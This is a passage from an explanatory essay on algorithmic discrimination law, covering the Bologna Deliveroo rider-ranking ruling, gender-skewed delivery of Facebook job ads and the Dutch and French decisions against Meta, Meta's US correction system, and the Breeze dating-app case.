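Deliveroo argued that the case was pointless because it had abolished the ranking on 2 November 2020. The judge answered that the unions were also asking for damages and a finding of discrimination. Deliveroo added that riders didn't have to book, since they could also log in whenever a zone had room. But Prisco had never found a free place that way, and the judge held that having another way to get work would not excuse discrimination in the booking system.

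Deliveroo argued that riders who were ill or on strike could log in and then refuse every order. But they would have had to travel to the delivery zone to log in, so sick riders could not have stayed at home, and the judge considered the trip incompatible with a strike. Cancelling a day ahead would not have worked either, because it would have given Deliveroo time to find replacements.

Deliveroo said that its system had no information about why riders missed sessions, and that this was intentional. The judge saw this lack of information as potentially discriminatory because it meant treating different situations alike. Madelli's testimony further weakened the company's case by showing that Deliveroo did correct scores in two situations, when an accident kept a rider from working consecutive shifts and when the app crashed. It also had a program that simulated attendance at the missed session.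 The company could therefore have made exceptions for strikes and illness but chose not to.

To justify the ranking, Deliveroo argued that a client may legitimately track whether self-employed workers turn up, without considering their reasons. The judge found this too abstract and unsupported by evidence. She objected only to the lack of any way for riders to excuse an absence on legally recognised grounds, not to a booking system or to rewards for cancelling early.

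The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000, publish the order on its website and in the riders' help pages, and pay for an extract in the newspaper La Repubblica. It could not order the company to change the ranking system because that system no longer existed.

Deliveroo complained that no real case of discrimination had emerged and that the ruling relied on "a hypothetical and potential evaluation", according to DP Tribune's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' Deliveroo rider ranking algorithm*. The order contains no figures on how many strikers lost their place in the ranking, but the law also covers rules that would put a group at a disadvantage. A union official testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they feared for their future shifts, and if that fear deterred them, there would be few strikers to count.

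Barbera (2021), in *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione*, discusses whether algorithmic discrimination could count as direct rather than indirect. This matters because companies can rarely justify direct discrimination by pointing to a legitimate aim.

### Disparate impact in the United States

The idea of indirect discrimination comes from the United States, where lawyers call it disparate impact. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than White workers, and the company could not show that they had much to do with the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company regardless of its intentions. In 1991 Congress wrote this legal standard into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment.

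Under Title VII, workers must show, usually with statistics, that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. If they cannot separate the parts of a decision process, they may challenge it as a whole, which could matter for a trained model. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that it refuses to adopt. In the EU, by contrast, the company must prove that its rule was necessary.

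The Bologna unions would probably have lost under Title VII. It does not cover union activity, which American labour law protects separately, and it generally does not protect independent contractors.

The federal government's recent changes to its Title VI regulations leave the Title VII test in place, because that test is part of a statute, which a president cannot repeal. Workers can still sue their employers, but they can expect less help from federal agencies.

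### Applying the test to a training objective

The phrase "provision, criterion or practice" is broad enough to cover almost every decision that turns a company's goals into one number. Courts have rarely had to apply it to a trained model, so it is hard to predict how they would. Suppose a delivery company trains a model to predict which riders will attend their sessions, and lets those it rates most likely to attend book first.

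| Choice | Example | Who might be at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Every missed session counts as a failure | Strikers and disabled riders |
| Weights | Friday evenings count extra | Jewish riders who keep the Sabbath |
| Averaging | The company checks accuracy only over all sessions | Small groups with unusual patterns of absence |
| Cut-off | Only the top 15% book first | Anyone whom the other choices have pushed down |

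In the Bologna case, the judge treated the contract's cancellation terms as the neutral rule and did not need the formula behind the scores. People who challenge a model could similarly describe the condition it imposes on them without identifying the parameter responsible.

Deliveroo's participation measure counted Friday evenings, though the unions did not raise the effect on riders whose religion keeps them from working then. A company could defend this choice more easily than the treatment of strikers, because customers want meals delivered on Friday evenings. It might still have to explain why it could not count other busy evenings instead for those riders.

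The accuracy of its model, which the company would probably cite in its defence, does not settle whether the ranking is necessary. Accuracy is relevant to whether the ranking is appropriate, since a ranking that predicts attendance badly would hardly serve the aim. But a rider who joined one strike may well join the next, so an accurate model may predict that strikers will miss more sessions. The better it predicts this, the more reliably it ranks them below other riders. If the company only needs to know how many riders will turn up on Saturday, it can include strikes in that forecast and leave them out of the score that decides who gets work.

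An exception for a rare case also tends to be cheap. Suppose riders book 1,000 sessions and miss 60 of them, 10 because of strikes or disability. If the company leaves out those 10, it can still judge reliability from the other 990, which include all 50 of the remaining absences. Training neglects small groups because they contribute so little to the average, but for the same reason a company will find it hard to prove that it had to neglect them. (On the support line, for instance, using model B for ordinary calls and model A for relay calls would solve more problems than using either model for everyone.)

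Deliveroo would have a better defence if exceptions were hard to make, for example because it had no workable way to check riders' reasons, or if it had tried to improve the model for a small group but had too little data. It could not easily have argued that checking was impossible, since it already asked for evidence of accidents.

Equal accuracy across groups isn't a complete defence either. A model might be right about 95% of union members and 95% of other riders, but wrongly predict that the remaining union members will be absent and that the remaining other riders will attend. Only the union members would lose work through its mistakes. Thomsen argues in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that unequal accuracy and unequal types of error are not bad in themselves, because a company could remove either inequality by making its predictions worse for the majority.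 On this view, indirect discrimination is wrong because of the harm it causes.

### Neglect that is not discrimination

People whom a model neglects have no claim under discrimination law unless they share a protected characteristic. Riders whose old phones often took 20 minutes to connect would fall to the third group, just as strikers did, but the law does not protect owners of old phones. If most of these riders were over 60, however, the rule might put an age group at a particular disadvantage. Patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain are also a neglected subgroup, but not having been treated yet is not a protected characteristic.

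The Bologna order is open to criticism because the judge extended her reasoning from strikes to illness and childcare, although the directive's list of grounds includes disability but not ordinary illness or parenthood. A rider with flu would probably have a weak claim under the directive. A parent might have a claim under the separate rules on sex discrimination if most riders who miss sessions to look after children are women.

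### New rules for platform work

Since the Bologna order, the EU has given riders some rights that do not depend on belonging to a protected group. The 2024 Platform Work Directive requires companies to tell workers the main parameters their automated systems use and how important each one is. That information would have been useful in Bologna, where the two sides disagreed about the effect of a late cancellation. Courts must also be able to order companies to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information.

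At least every two years, companies must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or ending its use. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and any other decision of "equivalent detriment". It is unclear whether this covers moving a rider down to a group that can book only an hour or two a week.

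Italy's version took effect on 2 December 2026. LavoriPubblici's *D.Lgs. 208/2026* (2026) explains that an automated decision to close an account is now void, although software may suspend one for up to 72 hours for reasons such as preventing fraud. Workers can demand a written explanation of automated decisions about their contract or working conditions within 15 days. They can then request a review, and the company must respond within 14 days.

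Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026) reports that the fines range from €3,000 to €10,000, or up to €60,000 for some violations that affect at least 50 workers. A €60,000 fine is less than €3 for each of Deliveroo's roughly 23,000 Italian riders, but the directive also provides for much larger fines when a company breaks the directive's data protection rules.

Only Italy, Estonia, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline for adopting the directive, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). In much of the EU, a rider who wants to challenge a ranking may still have to rely on older laws, such as the one the Bologna unions used.

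## Job advertisements on Facebook

A Facebook user who never sees a job advertisement doesn't know that the job exists, so bias in who sees these advertisements rarely leads to complaints. Researchers and campaigners have therefore bought job advertisements themselves and used Facebook's reports to advertisers to find out who saw them. They found that Facebook showed some jobs almost entirely to men and others almost entirely to women, even when the advertiser had not targeted either sex. In 2025 equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found this to be indirect discrimination.

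### How the auction chooses an audience

An advertiser decides who may see an advertisement, a choice known as targeting. Facebook then decides which of those people actually see it, which is known as delivery. Whenever there is space for an advertisement on a user's screen, all the advertisements for which that user is eligible compete in an automatic auction. Facebook's parent company, Meta, gives each one a total value, and the highest wins:

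total value = bid × predicted action rate + quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for an action, such as a click on a link. The predicted action rate is the chance that this user will take that action, which models estimate much as they do for the feed. The quality score depends partly on how often people hide the advertisement.

In an invented example, an employer bids €2 per click, and the model predicts that 1% of men and 0.8% of women will click. The advertisement's quality adds €2 per thousand views. A thousand views are then worth 10 × €2 + €2 = €22 if the users are men and 8 × €2 + €2 = €18 if they are women. Suppose the best competing advertisement is worth anything from €15 to €25 with equal probability. The job advertisement then wins 70% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. If equal numbers of men and women are online, 70% of its audience is male.

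A difference of 0.2 percentage points in predicted click rate thus makes men more than twice as likely as women to see the job advertisement. The effect is larger when the competing advertisements are closer in value. If they range only from €17 to €23, the audience is 83% male.

The employer gains very little from the uneven split. A thousand views split evenly between men and women would bring 9 clicks, and a 70:30 split brings 9.4. The employer also wants suitable applicants, and clicks are only a proxy for them.

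### Price and predicted interest

Women can be shown a job advertisement less often than men even when the model predicts that both are equally likely to click. Suppose the predicted chance is 1% for both, which makes the advertisement worth €22 for everyone, but other advertisers pay more to reach women. If competing advertisements range from €15 to €25 for men and from €18 to €28 for women, the job advertisement wins 70% of the auctions for men and only 40% of those for women. More accurate click predictions would not remove this gap. Even if women were more likely to click, at 1.1%, the advertisement would win only 60% of their auctions.

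In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found this pattern with an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran it in 191 countries without favouring either sex, and Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, so lack of interest is an unlikely explanation. Differences between countries in women's position at work did not explain the gap either. The best explanation was price, because many advertisers want to reach younger women and will pay more to do so.

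Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, looked at predicted interest instead. They advertised different jobs with the same targeting and budget, changing only the content of the advertisements. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female. Advertisements for jobs at taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black. A higher price for advertising to women can't explain the cashier result, because it would push all of these advertisements towards men.

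Another of their experiments suggests that the software makes some of these predictions before anyone has reacted to the advertisement. The researchers made the pictures in some advertisements nearly transparent, so that people saw a blank space but a computer could still read the image. Facebook delivered these advertisements to much the same audiences as the visible versions. The team also found evidence of the price effect when they changed only the daily budget, as advertisements with small budgets reached a larger share of men.

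Some of the skew might reflect qualifications, since more men than women have worked in the lumber industry. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) controlled for this by comparing advertisements for jobs with the same requirements. One pair sought delivery drivers for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for the grocery service Instacart, where more are women. On Facebook, the Domino's advertisement reached a more male audience than the Instacart one. The researchers found no similar skew on LinkedIn, so a platform can sell job advertisements without producing this skew.

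The campaign group Global Witness repeated such tests with real vacancies in several countries. Duffy and Dotto (2023), in *EU*, report that the group ran the advertisements in France and the Netherlands for two days at a time between February and April 2023. The British figures below come from an earlier Global Witness test. The Dutch figures come from *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice by Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants.

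| Country | Job | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Mechanic | 96% men |
| United Kingdom | Pilot | 75% men |
| United Kingdom | Psychologist | 77% women |
| United Kingdom | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| Netherlands | Mechanic | 96% men |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| India | Psychologist | 39% women |
| South Africa | Pilot | 45% women |

MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across the countries tested in 2022 and 2023, men made up 90.9% of the audience for ads for stereotypically male jobs and women made up 78.6% of the audience for ads for stereotypically female jobs.

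These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing who was eligible to see the advertisements. Men far outnumber women among Facebook's users in India, so an audience that is 39% female may contain more women than an even-handed system would have reached. Comparing jobs within one country gives better evidence. In Britain, the advertisements for mechanics and nursery nurses drew on the same population of Facebook users, so its sex ratio cannot explain why their audiences differed. The tests involved few advertisements and measured only who saw them, so they do not show how many people failed to apply for a job they would have wanted.

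### The Dutch and French decisions

Together with the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French Fondation des Femmes, Global Witness took its results to equality bodies. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. The complaint also alleged age discrimination, but the finding concerns gender.

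The Institute applied Dutch equal treatment law, which uses the same basic test as the Deliveroo case. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's summary of the decision, offering job advertisements on Facebook counts as a service, and a company must not discriminate when it provides one. The Global Witness tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to disprove. The Institute held that an unmonitored advertising algorithm can promote stereotypes, and that Meta must therefore investigate how far this happens and counteract it.

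That reasoning made the case much easier to bring, because the complainants did not have to explain how the algorithm worked or separate the effect of price from that of predicted interest. Meta would have to separate the two to choose a remedy. Meta's failure was that it could not show it had checked its system's results, whereas Deliveroo's, in the Bologna case, was that it ignored why riders missed their shifts.

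Meta did not comment on the decision. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto) quotes an earlier reply in which Meta said that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories. Meta also prohibits targeting these advertisements by age and requires advertisers to include everyone within at least 25 kilometres of a chosen location. These rules stop an employer from deliberately excluding women, but they do not affect delivery. They may even make the price effect harder to correct, because an employer who notices that few women have seen a vacancy cannot buy a second campaign aimed at women.

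Meta acknowledged to the Institute that gender can be one of the algorithm's data points, so the discrimination may in fact have been direct, which would make it harder to justify. On Thomsen's definition, a system treats groups differently in a direct way if its predictions depend on group membership, and in an indirect way if they depend only on something correlated with membership, such as height. A model that predicts fewer clicks on a mechanic's job because a user is a woman therefore treats her differently in a direct way. The Institute seems to have looked at the neutral practice as a whole, which is to show advertisements to the people most likely to respond.

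The French Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reports that the Defender found indirect sex discrimination and recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job advertisements non-discriminatory. The Defender gave the companies three months to report what they had done. Meta rejected the decision in November and said it was assessing its options.

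Neither decision is legally binding, but a court will have to consider the Institute's findings if someone takes the Dutch case further. The lawyer Anton Ekker told Dotto that the Dutch decision could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change the algorithm. The French watchdog cannot fine Meta, but it can publish a special report about an organisation that ignores its recommendations.

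The three months in the French decision ran out in January 2026. EU countries had until June 2026 to bring their laws into line with two directives on equality bodies, which should make such cases less dependent on campaigners. According to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, equality bodies should have the staff and technology under these directives to assess whether automated systems comply with discrimination law. An equality body could then run its own advertisements, and repeat them after a company says it has fixed the problem.

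The Council of Europe points out that EU rules on buying goods and services do not cover discrimination based on age, disability, religion or sexual orientation. EU employment law does cover age, so a 60-year-old who never sees a vacancy would have to argue that showing it is part of access to employment and not merely a service to Facebook's users.

### How Meta corrects delivery in the United States

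When the Dutch Institute told Meta to counteract stereotypes, the company already had a system for doing so in the United States. In June 2022 it settled a case in which the US Justice Department accused it of housing discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The department objected to Facebook's targeting tools and to its delivery of housing advertisements. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under that law, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

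The system works while an advertisement is running:

1. It estimates the make-up of the eligible audience by sex and race. Facebook does not ask American users for their race, so the system estimates it from surnames and home areas.
2. Once enough people have seen the advertisement, it measures the make-up of the actual audience.
3. If the two differ, it changes the value of the advertisement in later auctions so that more views go to people it has under-reached.
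4. It measures again and repeats the correction.

The measurements cover the audience as a whole, with random noise added to protect individuals. A model trained by reinforcement learning chooses the corrections and receives a higher reward when the gap between the eligible and actual audiences shrinks. This adds a goal that the auction's formula had left out.

This method can correct the skew from either cause, because it responds only to who saw the advertisement. In the invented example, it could raise the value of the job advertisement in women's auctions whether the model had predicted fewer clicks from women or women had cost more to reach.

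Under the settlement, by the end of 2023 the eligible and actual audiences had to differ by no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements by sex and for 81.0% by estimated race. If half the eligible audience is women, a 10% difference still allows a 60:40 split. An outside company checked the results, and court supervision was due to last until June 2026. Meta extended the system to job and credit advertisements in the United States, but not to Europe, which Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness called "outrageous".

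Meta's engineers reported that the system substantially reduced the gap in tests on live advertisements. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, outside researchers Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought real advertisements and also found that the system narrowed the difference between audiences. But it raised the price of each person reached, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reaches fewer people. The settlement also counts views instead of people, so Meta could meet a target by showing the same advertisement several times to the same few women.

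The researchers tried a simpler method of their own, which reached more people in every group and cost the advertiser less. The higher price therefore comes from how Meta built the correction. A company that complains about the cost of fair delivery should have to show that it has looked for a cheaper way.

### Whether a correction is itself discrimination

A system that raises an advertisement's value to reach more women treats people differently because of their sex, at least in effect. A man who would otherwise have seen the vacancy might complain that this is discrimination too. The Dutch Institute had considered a similar question in 2023, when the dating app Breeze asked whether it could adjust its algorithm.

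Breeze shows each user only a few profiles a day, so its choice of profiles matters more than on an app where people can keep scrolling. The algorithm predicts matches from profile texts and from whom people have liked, and has no access to photographs or ethnicity. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) reports that some users complained of too little ethnic diversity, and that the company then came to suspect it was showing dark-skinned users less often.

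A made-up example illustrates Breeze's explanation. Suppose 90% of users are light-skinned, and everyone likes 20% of the profiles from their own group and 10% of the others. The average light-skinned profile gets likes from 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19% of the people who see it, and the average dark-skinned profile from 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. An algorithm that favours popular profiles will put light-skinned people first, even for dark-skinned users, who like dark-skinned profiles twice as often.

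The Institute found that this was indirect discrimination. Because Breeze had offered no justification for it, the Institute held that the company was both allowed and required to correct the algorithm. It also held that a correction would not be positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one. The decision was advisory, as was the later one on Meta.

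The answer is convincing for the disadvantage that the algorithm adds. If Breeze stops mainly showing dark-skinned users the profiles that light-skinned users like, it makes better predictions and nobody has a reasonable complaint. The answer is less clear for the disadvantage that comes from users' own preferences, which the Institute said people are legally free to have. In the example, showing light-skinned users more profiles of dark-skinned users would replace views that have a 20% chance of a like with views that have a 10% chance. Some light-skinned users would also appear less often in other people's daily selections.

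The Institute did not say how far Breeze should go in correcting the bias, partly because no one had measured the problem. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the Institute accepted the company's assumptions without citing research, although studies of online dating make them plausible. Breeze doesn't record ethnicity, so it would struggle to tell whether a correction had worked. EU data protection law generally prevents companies from using such sensitive data in a model. The Council of Europe notes that the EU's AI Act makes an exception, under strict safeguards, for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems.

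American regulators might be less receptive to the Institute's argument, because the US health department has complained that disparate-impact rules encourage decisions by race. Meta may find this objection easier to answer because its system uses figures for whole audiences to correct an advertisement's overall reach, and does not set a quota for each user's screen.

### Equal audiences that help nobody

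A correction can also produce an equal audience without showing the job to any more women. In the original auction example, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online.

| Change to the auction | Men who see the job | Women who see the job | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Lower the value for men | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Adjust both values | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Raise the value for women | 700 | 700 | 50% |

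A regulator who checks only the share of women cannot tell the three corrections apart. Lowering the value for men means that 400 fewer men see the advertisement and no more women do. Imana, Shen and colleagues criticise the US settlement for allowing this, since its targets cover the difference between audiences but not their size.

Philosophers call the problem levelling down. Thomsen objects on this ground to requiring equal accuracy, and also to requiring equal outcomes. In one of his examples, half of the tumours in a majority group are malignant, compared with a fifth in a minority group. A perfectly accurate test will diagnose cancer more often in the majority. A hospital could equalise the rates only by giving some patients the wrong diagnosis, and there is no reason to do that.

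Some egalitarians reply that levelling down can be better in one respect, because the result is more equal, even if it is worse overall. Thomsen answers that egalitarians care about how well people's whole lives go, and that equal rates of diagnosis or equal audiences are a poor guide to this. Egalitarians should also object that a rule requiring equal rates applies just as strictly when it takes something from a disadvantaged group as when it takes something from a privileged one.

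The cancer example is a weaker guide to job advertisements, because a diagnosis is either right or wrong for each patient, whereas a woman who would make a good mechanic benefits from seeing the vacancy whatever other women do. An unequal audience can indicate that people like her are missing out, even if equality is not the goal. A regulator could keep the test and avoid levelling down by also requiring that the number of women reached rise, which would rule out the second row of the table.

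Raising the value for women also requires 400 extra views, which must come from a larger budget, from Meta or from competing advertisements. If the employer has one vacancy, hiring a woman means that someone else doesn't get the job. Thomsen discusses this difficulty using the example of a university with 100 places, where a different ranking changes who gets in but not how many people are turned away. He answers that the same loss can harm some people and groups more than others. On this view, the case for showing the mechanic's job to more women depends on how much they lose by missing it, compared with the men who would see it less often, and a count of views cannot measure that.
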